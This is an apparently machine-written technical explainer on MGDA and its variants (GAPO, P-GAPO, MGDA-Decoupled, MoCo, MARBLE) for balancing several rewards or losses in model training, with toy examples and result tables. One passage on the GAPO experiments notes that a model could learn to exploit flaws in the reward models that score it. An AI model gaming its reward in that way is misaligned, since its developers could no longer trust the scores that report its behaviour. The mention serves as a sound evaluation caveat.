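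With a single loss, rescaling the gradient by positive factors can't make the update conflict with that loss, because its inner product with the original gradient stays positive, as Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAdam*. With several losses, the update differs from each individual gradient, and rescaling can make its inner product with one of them negative. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measured how often optimisers cause such conflicts in networks that solve differential equations, using a method whose combined gradient never conflicts with any loss. After the optimiser transformed that gradient, the update conflicted with at least one loss in up to 86.3% of steps, depending on the problem and the optimiser.

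One repair, from Hattler and colleagues, is to drop every coordinate where Adam's update and the combined gradient have opposite signs, and enlarge the rest to compensate. This makes harmful updates rarer, but they can still happen. It cut the error by 19% to 28% on three equations, but the tests did not include language models.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the gradients the solver receives. If these are estimated from a small batch, a reward can get zero weight because it happened to look compatible with the others in that sample.

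### A toy problem in which plain MGDA stalls

Vári-Kakas and colleagues constructed a problem with two parameters that shows how training can stall although a perfect solution exists. The losses are

L_1 = θ_1² + (θ_2 − 1)²,

L_2 = 20[exp((‖θ‖² − 1)²) − 1].

L_1 is an ordinary bowl with its lowest point at (0, 1). L_2 is zero everywhere on the unit circle, where ‖θ‖ = 1, and rises steeply on both sides of it. The point (0, 1) lies on the circle, so both losses reach their minimum of zero there.

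Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where L_1 is 2.08 and L_2 is about 2.16. The losses are similar, but the gradient g_1 is (1.6, −2.4), with a length of 2.9, while g_2 is about (−22.7, 5.7), with a length of 23.4. The gradients conflict, and MGDA gives L_1 a weight of 0.91. As the parameters approach the circle, g_2 shrinks towards zero and the weight moves to L_2. In the experiment, plain MGDA stalled near the circle and never reached (0, 1). Fixed equal weights got to within 0.01 of that point in 1,201 steps.

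L_2 is at its minimum everywhere on the circle, so g_2 is zero there and every point on the circle is Pareto stationary. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* notes that MGDA terminates at such a point.

L_1 may still be far from its minimum. On the circle it equals 2(1 − θ_2), which is 2 at the point (1, 0) and 4 at the bottom. Moving along the circle towards (0, 1) would lower L_1 without raising L_2, but MGDA does not take steps that leave one loss unchanged. Training with equal fixed weights does take such steps, because its update on the circle is half of g_1.

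Equal progress does not explain how this run reached the circle so early. L_1 and L_2 start almost equal, so if they fell at the same rate, L_2 could not reach zero while L_1 was still large. With exact gradients and very small steps along d, the parameters would follow a path just inside the circle to the shared optimum.

The likely explanation is Adam, which the experiment used with a learning rate of 0.005. Both coordinates of d are negative at the start, so Adam's first step adds 0.005 to each parameter. That lowers L_1 by about 0.004 and L_2 by about 0.085, roughly 21 times as much. If later steps kept the same direction, the parameters would reach the circle at (1, 0) after 40 steps, with L_1 still at 2.

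From a different starting point, plain MGDA stalls even without Adam. At (0.8, −0.5), L_1 is 2.89 and L_2 is only 0.24. Both losses fall by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 2.65. The parameters therefore reach the circle near (0.95, −0.32) and stop there, with L_1 at 2.65, only 8% below its initial value.

Varam and AlHajri report a different kind of stall in a toy problem where the first loss has two local minima, only one of which also minimises the second loss. From three starting points, MGDA, a weighted sum and three other methods all ended at a Pareto stationary point where the second loss was still above zero. Training stalls here because the gradients cancel each other, not because one vanishes, and fixed weights don't prevent it. The stall on the circle, by contrast, can happen only if the method is free to move all the weight to the finished loss.

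### Lopsided weights in computer vision

Computer vision researchers observed very uneven MGDA weights before the method became common in language-model training. In *MaxGNR*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one network on three tasks from NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with 795 training images. The network labelled the objects in an image (segmentation), estimated the distance to each point (depth) and predicted which way each surface faces (surface normals). MGDA's weights made the network focus on surface normals alone.

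| Training | Segmentation overlap, % (higher is better) | Absolute depth error (lower is better) | Mean angular error of surface normals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 26.15 | 0.6655 | 30.57 |
| Shared network, equal weights | 28.32 | 0.6196 | 31.80 |
| Shared network, MGDA | 22.38 | 0.7414 | 30.50 |

With equal weights, the shared network improved segmentation and depth but worsened surface normal prediction, which Fan and colleagues connect with small gradients. MGDA slightly beat the separate network on surface normals, and by more on the median error (23.85 against 25.12), but did worse than both equal weights and the separate network on segmentation and absolute depth error. Its relative depth error was lower than the separate network's (27.51 against 27.89).

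Differences in scale probably explain much of this, since the three losses measure different things in different units. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because the network was trained with Adam on batches of two images, so optimiser effects and sampling noise may also have contributed.

### Did MGDA ever promise balance?

This behaviour is arguably consistent with what the method guarantees. Désidéri proved convergence only to a Pareto stationary point, and his 2009 report left trade-offs between criteria to a separate, later phase. The method doesn't guarantee how much each objective will improve, and it has no input for priorities. Li and colleagues count the lack of a priority input as a separate limitation from uneven progress. Varam and AlHajri go further and argue that treating objectives as equals is wrong for problems with a main goal and several side conditions, because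 a side condition can then halt progress on the main goal.

MGDA's bias toward short gradients can be useful. Lyu and colleagues trained image classifiers on tasks that arrived at different times, so tasks already learned had small gradients and new ones had large gradients. In one of two test settings on handwritten characters, averaging the gradients gave a final accuracy of 43.8% and severe forgetting of earlier tasks. With MGDA, the classifiers forgot far less and reached 52.8%. In the other setting, MGDA reached 84.9% and averaging reached 89.3%. A developer who wants to preserve a model's harmlessness while teaching it something new might accept slower learning.

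The objection is sound where rewards trade off against each other. A developer who cares more about helpfulness than brevity can't blame MGDA for ignoring a preference they never specified. But the toy problem has no such trade-off. On the circle, L_1 is 2 and L_2 is 0 at (1, 0), while both are 0 at (0, 1), so anyone who cares about L_1 at all would choose (0, 1).

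## Rescaling the gradients before choosing weights

Plain MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients, regardless of why they are short. One remedy is to rescale the gradients before solving the min-norm problem. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), from Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by a power of its own length. MGDA-Decoupled, from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, divides each gradient by the corresponding loss. GAPO keeps the guarantee that a small enough step improves every reward, but MGDA-Decoupled loses it because it applies the weights computed from the rescaled gradients to the original ones.

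### Dividing by a power of the length

GAPO replaces each gradient g_i with

h_i = g_i / ‖g_i‖^p,

finds the weights α_i that make the combination of the h_i as short as possible, and uses d = α_1 h_1 + … + α_m h_m as the update. With p = 0 this is plain MGDA. With p = 1 every h_i has length 1, which gives normalised MGDA. With p = 2 the order of the lengths reverses, so a gradient of length 10 becomes one of length 0.1.

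The theorem about the shortest vector in a convex hull holds for any set of vectors, including the rescaled gradients. Therefore d·h_i ≥ ‖d‖² for every i, with equality wherever α_i is positive. Multiplying both sides by ‖g_i‖^p gives

d·g_i ≥ ‖d‖² ‖g_i‖^p.

The right-hand side is positive unless d or g_i is zero, so a small enough step still improves every reward. Rewards with a positive weight now improve in proportion to the p-th power of their gradient's length, rather than equally. Li and colleagues prove both results.

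In the running example, with g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), the lengths are 10 and 1, so the ratio of progress should be 1, 10 and 100 for the three values of p:

| p | α_1 | α_2 | Update d | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 | Share of possible gain, reward 1 | Share of possible gain, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain MGDA) | 0.062 | 0.938 | (0.057, 0.750) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 7.5% | 75% |
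| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | (0.200, 0.400) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.062 | (0.057, 0.050) | 0.57 | 0.0057 | 75% | 7.5% |

The last two columns give each reward's progress as a share of what a step of the same length along its own gradient would achieve. Normalised MGDA makes these shares equal, while plain MGDA equalises absolute progress. With p = 2, the shares are as unequal as under plain MGDA, but the other reward gets the larger one.

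The exponent also determines how the method responds to a change of units. If a developer multiplies one reward's scores by ten and all weights stay positive, that reward's progress relative to the others, measured in the original units, changes by a factor of 10^(p−1). It falls to a tenth under plain MGDA, stays the same with p = 1 and grows tenfold with p = 2. Only p = 1 makes the direction of the update independent of units, which is a good reason to prefer it.

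These updates are more alike than the weights in the table make them look, because those weights apply to the rescaled gradients. On the original gradients, with the weights normalised to sum to one, reward 1 has a weight of 0.062 for p = 0, 0.091 for p = 1 and 0.132 for p = 2. All three lie in the narrow range, from about 0.057 to 0.143, in which both rewards improve. Raising p moves the weight from near the bottom of that range towards the top, but no value of p takes it outside.

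### With two rewards, the weights are always one half

Let u_1 and u_2 be two gradients scaled to unit length, and let c be their inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The two-gradient formula then gives

α_1 = (1 − c) / (2 − 2c) = ½.

The angle cancels out of the formula, which fails only for c = 1, where the gradients point the same way and any weights give the same update. For c = −1, the two equally weighted gradients cancel, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point.

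With two rewards, normalised MGDA needs no solver because it simply averages the two unit gradients. The average bisects the angle between them, so each reward gets the same share of its possible gain, √((1 + c)/2). For c = −0.6 that is 45%, as in the table, and for c = −0.99 it is 7%. A nearly optimised reward can therefore still hold back another if their gradients point in almost opposite directions, but no longer merely because its gradient is short.

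Normalised MGDA is older than GAPO. Désidéri's later paper on the method, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification*, already reports that experiments had shown the importance of scaling. In *Follow the bisector* (2020), Katrutsa, Merkulov and colleagues proposed the version with unit-length gradients and proved that its update makes the same angle with every gradient that has a positive weight.

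Katrutsa and colleagues tested normalised MGDA on images of two handwritten digits, one in the top-left corner and one in the bottom-right, with a separate loss for each. When the losses had similar sizes, normalised and plain MGDA both recognised the top-left digit about 96% of the time. After they multiplied the bottom-right loss by 50, the normalised method's accuracy on the top-left digit was still 95.5%, while plain MGDA's fell to 10.3%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

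This result supports normalisation, but the min-norm weights don't fully explain it. The top-left loss kept its original scale, so it should have had the shorter gradient and the larger weight. The layers that serve only the bottom-right digit may be part of the cause. Katrutsa and colleagues trained them with ordinary gradient descent, so the factor of 50 made those layers' steps 50 times as large. However, the normalised run also took these larger steps and still worked.

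### Three or more rewards

With more than two rewards, the min-norm weights still depend on the gradients after normalising, and a weight can still be zero. *Chebyshev Center-Based Direction Selection for Multi-Objective Optimization and Training PINNs* (Yoon, Bae and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the unit gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1)/3, for which the weights are ½, ½ and 0. As under plain MGDA, the reward with zero weight does well. It gets 94% of its possible gain, while the other two get 71%. A rival method called ConFIG gives every reward the same share of its possible gain, but in this example that share is only 58%.

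Yoon and colleagues derive normalised MGDA differently. They start from the cone of directions that make no loss worse and look for the direction furthest from its sides, because near a side one of the rewards barely improves. This direction maximises the smallest share of possible gain across the rewards. The dual of that maximisation is the min-norm problem on unit gradients, so the derivation gives p = 1 directly and there is no exponent to tune.

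The solver matters most when one reward differs from several similar ones. Vári-Kakas and colleagues give an example with four similar gradients and a fifth that opposes them. Suppose the four are copies of (1, 0) and the fifth is (−0.6, 0.8), so all have unit length. The plain average is (0.68, 0.16), and progress on the fifth reward is −0.28. Normalised MGDA gives the fifth gradient half the weight and divides the rest among the four copies, so progress is 0.2 on all five rewards. If a developer added three more helpfulness rewards to one for harmlessness, the helpfulness rewards would outweigh harmlessness with the average but not with the solver.

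Yoon and colleagues' method had lower error than both plain MGDA and Adam without gradient balancing on all five differential equations they tested. It reduced plain MGDA's error by a factor of between about 2 (from 0.126 to 0.060) and about 100 (from 0.754 to 0.007). The equation with the largest improvement has only two losses, so normalisation alone must account for it. Differential equations suit the method because their losses often differ greatly in scale. Rewards for a language model may differ less, particularly if the training algorithm has already standardised their advantages.

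### How long the update should be

Dividing the gradients by their lengths determines the direction of d but not how far the model should move. That distance matters because, under plain MGDA, a nearly finished reward could slow the others by making the update short. The table shows progress on reward 1 in the running example, with g_2 at its original length of 1 and then shrunk to 0.01 in the same direction. The last three rows all use the same direction as GAPO with p = 1.

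| Method | Progress on reward 1, ‖g_2‖ = 1 | Progress on reward 1, ‖g_2‖ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MGDA | 0.57 | 0.00006 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Weights on the original gradients rescaled to sum to one | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| Update multiplied by the geometric mean of the gradient lengths | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Unit-length update multiplied by its total progress on all rewards | 22 | 20 |

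Katrutsa and colleagues rescale the weights so that the update lies in the convex hull of the original gradients. This brings back much of the slowdown, although reward 1 still improves about 600 times faster than under plain MGDA. *MOLE* (2022), a method for exploring problems with many local optima, uses the geometric mean. The last row shows Yoon and colleagues' rule, under which a vanishing gradient hardly affects the length. The choice matters less with Adam, because Adam's rescaling cancels any constant factor.

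Normalising also causes a problem when a gradient is nearly zero, because dividing by its length turns it into a unit vector whose direction can change abruptly. *MOLE* describes this as a discontinuity at points where one of the gradients vanishes. In the toy problem from the last section, g_2 points in opposite directions just inside and just outside the circle, and normalised MGDA gives it half the weight on both sides. According to Vári-Kakas and colleagues, the path therefore zigzags along the circle, which wastes steps.

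*A global Barzilai and Borwein's gradient normalization descent method for multiobjective optimization* (2024) divides each gradient by its length plus a small constant. A gradient as long as the constant then has length one half, and one much shorter than the constant stays close to zero. This removes the discontinuity, but such a short gradient can again shrink the whole update, as under plain MGDA.

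### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on the fine-tuned Mistral-7B described in the first section. They trained the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the advantage. The two rewards came from the helpfulness and harmlessness models of the Safe RLHF project. All training used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The evaluation used held-out prompts from that dataset and about 8,550 from HH-RLHF, another collection of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

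The comparison also included Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL, which starts with equal weights on the two rewards and adjusts them during training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses | HH-RLHF: helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75.2% |
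| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% | 7.62 | 5.70 | 75.8% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% | 12.37 | 8.54 | 86.8% |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% | 10.90 | 8.22 | 84.0% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 12.56 | 9.82 | 89.5% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% | 12.87 | 9.58 | 88.9% |

Both versions of GAPO beat plain MGDA on both rewards in both datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the version with p = 1 raised harmlessness by about 2 points and helpfulness by only 0.14. On HH-RLHF, it raised each by about 1.6 points.

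With only two rewards, both weights are always one half when p = 1, so the gain over plain MGDA comes from normalisation. The run therefore does not test whether a min-norm solver is useful once the gradients have unit length.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness rose with p, but harmlessness rose from 5.94 to 7.92 and then fell to 6.81. This is also not what the theory would suggest if one reward had the longer gradient throughout training, because raising p should then have favoured that reward steadily. Which reward had the longer gradient may have changed during training, or the differences may partly be noise, since the table gives no spread over repeated runs.

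In a second evaluation, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before training. It judged helpfulness on 129 prompts unlikely to elicit harmful content and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to elicit it. Here p = 1 did much better than p = 2, although their reward scores had been close. Li and colleagues take this as evidence for standard normalisation, which the argument about units also supports.

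The GPT-4o comparison matters because the main scores come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so a model that had learned to exploit their flaws would also score well. The scores also need careful interpretation on HH-RLHF, where the model trained only on helpfulness scored 9.44, below every method in the table that adapts its weights except Safe RLHF. Training on a single reward evidently doesn't give an upper limit for that reward's score when the prompts come from another dataset.

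Li and colleagues name testing only one base model as a limitation, since other models may start with a different balance between the rewards. Their use of last-layer gradients is another limitation, because the update no longer bisects the angle between the full gradients if the ratio of lengths in the last layer differs from the ratio in the whole model. In the running example, if the two last-layer gradients were equally long, normalising would leave the lengths of the full gradients in a ratio of 10 to 1. Their average would then be proportional to (4.7, 0.4), and reward 2 would get worse.

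It is also unclear which update the paper's experiment used. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but the implementation appendix applies them to the original losses. With two rewards and p = 1, the appendix version is the same as training with equal fixed weights. With p = 2, it would give most of the weight to the longer gradient, and reward 2 in the running example would get worse. If the experiment followed the appendix, it did not test normalisation. A run with equal fixed weights would have helped to show which version was used, but the results table doesn't include one.

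### P-GAPO: normalised gradients with chosen weights

GAPO has no input for a developer's priorities. Li and colleagues therefore propose a second version, P-GAPO, which drops the solver and uses

d = λ_1 g_1/‖g_1‖ + … + λ_m g_m/‖g_m‖,

with positive preference weights λ_i that sum to one and stay fixed throughout training. P-GAPO is fixed weighting on unit-length gradients. With two rewards and λ_1 = λ_2 = ½, it is identical to GAPO with p = 1.

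When preferences are unequal, P-GAPO's update may not be a common descent direction. With two rewards, the one with the smaller preference improves only if the ratio of the smaller λ to the larger exceeds −c, where c is again the cosine between the gradients. For preferences of 0.4 and 0.6, both rewards improve as long as c is above −0.67. For 0.2 and 0.8, c must be above −0.25. In the running example c is −0.6, so both rewards improve with the first pair, but the less preferred reward gets worse with the second.

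Li and colleagues trained models using P-GAPO with helpfulness preferences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared them on PKU-SafeRLHF with models trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6 and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods clearly beat Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of two models, each trained on one reward. Li and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum has an advantage under strong preferences because it optimises the main reward directly, much like training on that reward alone.

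Comparing the methods at equal λ is less informative than comparing the full range of trade-offs each one offers, because λ has a different meaning in each method. In the running example, a preference of 0.5 in P-GAPO corresponds to a weight of 0.09 on the original gradient of reward 1. Across the full range, the evidence favours P-GAPO in the middle and the weighted sum towards the ends.

The preferences also do not determine a final trade-off the way fixed weights do. With two rewards and λ_1 > λ_2, progress on reward 1 is at least (λ_1 − λ_2)‖g_1‖, however strongly the gradients conflict. With exact gradients and very small steps, reward 1 therefore keeps improving until its gradient vanishes.

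Take the one-parameter example from the first section, with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, training stops at θ = 0.2, a compromise between the two minima. Under P-GAPO with the same numbers, the unit gradients between 0 and 1 are 1 and −1, so the update throughout that range is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and θ falls until it reaches 0, the minimum of the first loss. With equal preferences, the update is zero anywhere between 0 and 1, so θ stops as soon as it enters that range.

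Real runs may stop before reaching that point. Li and colleagues trained for only two epochs, with a KL penalty in each objective and a learning rate that decreased on a schedule. Still, a developer who uses P-GAPO should expect the balance between the rewards to depend on the length of training as well as on λ.

### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing by the loss

Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that unit-length gradients treat a nearly solved objective and a barely improved one as equally urgent. MGDA-Decoupled, which they developed for DPO, uses the losses to tell the two apart. At each step it finds the weights that minimise

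‖α_1 g_1/L_1 + … + α_m g_m/L_m‖²,

again non-negative and summing to one. It then applies those weights to the original gradients, so the update is d = α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m.

With two rewards, the reward with the smaller ratio ‖g_i‖/L_i gets the larger weight. The inverse, L_i/‖g_i‖, is how far the parameters would have to move for the loss to reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate, which gives a rough estimate of their distance from the minimum. For the loss ½x², the estimate is x/2, half the true distance.

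The same quantity appears in the Polyak step size, a classical rule for gradient descent on a single loss. The rule sets the step size to (L − L*)/‖g‖², where L* is the lowest value the loss can take, so the parameters move a distance of (L − L*)/‖g‖. MGDA-Decoupled assumes that L* is close to zero for every reward.

The toy problem meets this assumption, since both losses can reach zero. At the starting point, the estimated distances are 0.72 for L_1 and 0.09 for L_2, each about half the true distance. The two losses are nearly equal there, so dividing by them changes little, and L_1 gets a weight of 0.91, as under plain MGDA. Near the circle, the two methods differ. L_2 falls with the square of the distance to the circle, but its gradient falls only in proportion to that distance, so g_2/L_2 becomes longer as L_2 approaches zero. The weight therefore moves to L_1, which still needs to be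 reduced, whereas plain MGDA moves it to L_2.

In the experiment, MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the shared optimum in 265 steps, and normalised MGDA in 319. These counts come from one starting point in a problem with two parameters, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a language model.

### When the losses are not comparable

Dividing by the loss works as intended only if the losses measure progress on a common scale. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that all their objectives use the same DPO loss. Multiplying a loss by ten does not change the weights, because its gradient also becomes ten times larger. But the weights apply to the original gradients, so that loss still has ten times the influence on the update, as it would with fixed weighting.

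Even in DPO, the lowest possible loss may be well above zero. If 70% of annotators prefer one response and 30% the other, the average loss on such pairs cannot fall below 0.61. If the model reaches that minimum for one reward, the gradient vanishes but the loss stays at 0.61. The rescaled gradient therefore also shrinks to zero, and that reward gets nearly all the weight. Training then stalls as it does under plain MGDA.

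The division also has no effect at the start of DPO training, when every margin is 0 and every loss is therefore log 2, or about 0.69. The weights are the same as those of plain MGDA until the losses differ. Vári-Kakas and colleagues leave plain MGDA out of their language-model comparison on the UltraFeedback dataset, so we can't tell from that comparison how much the division adds.

In reinforcement learning, the loss is an even worse guide to how much a reward can still improve. GRPO's advantages average to zero for each prompt, so the surrogate loss can be zero at the start of an update even when its gradient is not. Dividing the gradient by this loss would be meaningless, so a developer would need another measure.

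### Why MGDA-Decoupled can make a reward worse

The theorem behind MGDA guarantees progress along the shortest vector the solver can find, which here is a weighted combination of the g_i/L_i. MGDA-Decoupled instead moves along the combination of the g_i with the same weights. The two vectors point in the same direction if all the losses are equal, but generally they do not, so the guarantee no longer holds.

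In the running example, let L_1 be 10 and L_2 be 1. The rescaled gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), both of unit length, so the weights are one half each. Combining the rescaled gradients with these weights gives (0.2, 0.4), which improves both rewards. The same weights applied to the original gradients give their average, which makes reward 2 worse. For these two gradients, MGDA-Decoupled improves both rewards only if L_1 is between about 0.92 and 2.3 times L_2.

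This contradicts the paper's description of the method as finding a shared descent direction, unless the losses are close enough. DPO losses that all start at 0.69 may well stay close enough for much of training. A developer can check by monitoring d·g_i for every reward.

A method can divide each gradient by its loss and still guarantee that every loss falls if the step is small enough. LibMTL, an open-source library for training one network on several tasks, includes a version of MGDA that its developers adapted from Sener and Koltun's code and that can divide each gradient by its length, its loss or the product of the two. When it works directly with the gradients of the shared parameters, it applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, so the guarantee holds. But each gradient's contribution to the update is then also divided by its loss, which reduces the influence of the rewards with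 the highest losses. MGDA-Decoupled avoids that reduction by applying the weights to the original gradients.

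## Noisy gradients, silent rewards and computational shortcuts

The examples so far used exact gradients. In training, the solver receives estimates from a batch of prompts, and errors in these estimates distort the weights in ways that don't average out. Some batches contain no information about one of the rewards. Calculating a separate gradient for every reward also takes a lot of compute, so several methods reuse old weights or derive them from something smaller than the gradients.

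### Why weights from a sampled batch are biased

With fixed weights, errors in the gradients cancel over many batches, so the average update equals the update from the true gradients. MGDA computes its weights from the same batch as the gradients they multiply, so the two sets of errors are correlated. The effect can be severe even with a single parameter. Suppose three kinds of batch are equally likely:

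| Batch | g_1 | g_2 | MGDA update | Equal-weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1.37 | 1.37 | −0.27 | 1.37 |

The true gradients are the averages, 1.37 for both rewards, so lowering the parameter improves both. MGDA on the true gradients would lower it, and equal weights lower it on average, but MGDA on the sampled gradients raises it on average and makes both rewards worse. Batches A and B each have a strong signal for only one reward, and the smaller gradient limits MGDA's update. In batch C both gradients point in the wrong direction, but they are equal, so MGDA applies them at full size.

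*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* traces the bias to the two-gradient formula. The sampled gradients appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the average of the weights generally differs from the weights computed from the average gradients.

Noise also makes a gradient look longer than it is, because the squared length of a noisy estimate is on average the true squared length plus the variance. Take two perpendicular gradients of length 1. If the estimate of one has a variance of 3, its squared length averages 4, and its weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. *GAC* (2026), which combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, reports that the raw reinforcement-learning gradients had three to five times higher variance. It therefore scales them to unit length before running MGDA and similar solvers. This removes the effect of noise on length but leaves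 the direction as noisy as before.

### Tracked gradients and independent samples

Larger batches reduce the bias. According to Chen and colleagues, the first convergence proof for MGDA with sampled gradients needed a batch size that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Step 1,000 would use a thousand times as many samples as step 1, and in reinforcement learning the model has to generate them all.

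*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* introduced a method called MoCo in 2022 that works with a constant batch size. It keeps a running estimate y_i of each per-reward gradient and moves it a fraction β of the way towards the gradient h_i from the newest batch:

y_i ← y_i + β(h_i − y_i).

With β = 0.1, the estimate mostly reflects the last ten or twenty batches, so it is less noisy than a single batch's gradient but slightly out of date. MoCo then moves the weights one small step towards the min-norm solution for the tracked gradients, and updates the model with the weighted sum of those gradients. In the example above, both tracked gradients and the update would settle near 1.37.

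The paper proves that the update approaches the true MGDA direction and that the model approaches a Pareto stationary point. Its most general bound on the measured distance from stationarity is very weak. It falls only with the twelfth root of the number of steps, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many steps. If the losses stay bounded and the gradient estimates are more accurate, the bound falls with the square root, and halving it takes four times as many steps.

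MoCo's results on the indoor scenes of NYUv2 were much more balanced than MGDA's. Its segmentation overlap was 40.3%, against 30.5% for MGDA, and its mean error on surface normals was slightly higher (26.7 against 24.9). But the paper lists MoCo, and not MGDA, among the methods it ran on an attention-based network, so the network may explain part of the gap. On ten simulated robot tasks, adding MoCo's correction to CAGrad, another gradient-combining method, raised the success rate from 83% to 86%. This may be chance, since the standard errors were 4.5 and 2.2 points.

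Another method, CR-MOGM, reduces the bias by averaging the weights over time instead of the gradients. This makes the weights less correlated with the current gradients. That is enough in the one-parameter example, where the average update is 1.37 for any weights that come from earlier, independent batches.

MoDo, from *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023), draws two independent batches. The inner product of g_i from the first batch and g_j from the second equals the true inner product on average, because the two errors are unrelated. MoDo uses these products to update the weights in small steps, and *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) takes the same approach. Solving the min-norm problem from scratch with the same products would bring the bias back, because the solution is a non-linear function of them.

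The newest theory is more favourable to the plain method. Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, proved that with linearly growing batches, the squared length of the true MGDA update falls roughly as 1/T after T steps, whereas the previous bound fell only as 1/T^(1/4). The proof uses the fact that a small error in the gradients can change the direction of d a lot but changes its length by no more than the size of the error.

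With a constant batch size B, the same theorem leaves a remainder that does not shrink with more steps. For two rewards, it is 8σ²/B, where σ² bounds the variance of a single-sample gradient. Using tracked gradients with exact min-norm weights removes this remainder, and Chen proved that this version of MoCo converges at the square-root rate without assuming bounded losses. These results concern only the approach to Pareto stationarity, so they don't establish which rewards will have improved by then.

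### When a reward gives no signal

GRPO's gradient for a reward is zero if, for every prompt in a batch, all responses score the same on that reward. This is common when a reward seldom varies. If 1% of prompts produce responses with different scores, 53% of batches of 64 prompts contain no such prompt.

With g_2 = 0, the two-gradient formula gives

α_1 = (0 − g_1)·0 / ‖g_1‖² = 0.

The silent reward gets a weight of 1, so the update is zero and the batch doesn't train the model on reward 1 either. The same happens with any number of rewards. Normalised MGDA would have to divide zero by zero. Adding a small constant to the length avoids dividing by zero, but the result is still a zero vector, so there is no update. The simplest remedy is to leave the silent reward out of the solver for that batch.

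A tiny gradient that consists mostly of noise is harder to detect. Plain MGDA gives it nearly all the weight and barely moves the model. Normalised MGDA scales it up to unit length, so an arbitrary direction counts as much as a well-measured one. With two rewards, half the weight goes to noise. In a model with millions of parameters, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the other reward's gradient, so that reward gets about 71% of the gain it would get from a step of the same length along its own gradient.

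With more rewards, a noisy gradient can get more than an equal share of the weight. Suppose four unit gradients have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and a fifth is random. The random one gets a weight of 0.38 and the others get 0.15 each, because the solver gives more weight to a gradient that is less aligned with the others.

### Reusing the weights between steps

Unlike MGDA, a fixed weighted sum needs only one backward pass, because only the gradient of the sum has to be computed (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). Xu, Ju and colleagues observed in *PSMGD* (2024) that MGDA's weights often change little over short intervals, so their method solves the min-norm problem only every R steps. It averages each solution with the previous weights and trains on the resulting weighted sum of the losses until the next solve.

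This made each epoch 5.8 times faster than with MGDA on a dataset with 11 molecular properties, and 1.8 times faster on NYUv2 with three tasks. Fixed weights were still about a quarter faster. Results also improved, with segmentation overlap on NYUv2 at 35.4%, against 30.5% for MGDA. That fits the argument about correlation, because between solves the weights come from an earlier batch than the gradients.

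*MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on five rewards. Three come from models that score general image quality or agreement with the prompt (PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore). The other two are more specialised. OCR measures whether text in the image is legible and correct, and GenEval measures whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Most images are informative about only some of the rewards. A picture of a cat, for example, gives no signal for OCR.

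MARBLE works as follows:

1. Score every generated image on all five rewards and compute a separate advantage for each.
2. Every 10 steps, compute one gradient per reward, scale each to unit length and solve the min-norm problem.
3. On those steps, multiply the resulting direction by the average length of the original gradients and use it as the reward part of the update.
4. Smooth the weights: the new ones are 0.7 times the previous smoothed weights plus 0.3 times the fresh solution.
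5. On the steps in between, combine the five advantages with the smoothed weights and run a single backward pass for the rewards.
6. Add the gradient of the KL penalty separately on every step.

Step 5 depends on the form of the loss. For each image, the loss is rL⁺ + (1 − r)L⁻, where L⁺ draws the model towards the image and L⁻ pushes it away. The advantage A enters only through r = ½ + A/(2A_max), with A_max = 5. Because r is a straight-line function of A and the weights sum to one, the weighted average of the five values of r is the value of r for the combined advantage Ā = α_1A_1 + … + α_5A_5. Therefore

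gradient of the loss for Ā = α_1 g_1 + … + α_5 g_5.

The equality is exact as long as no advantage exceeds A_max, and Zhao and colleagues never saw that happen.

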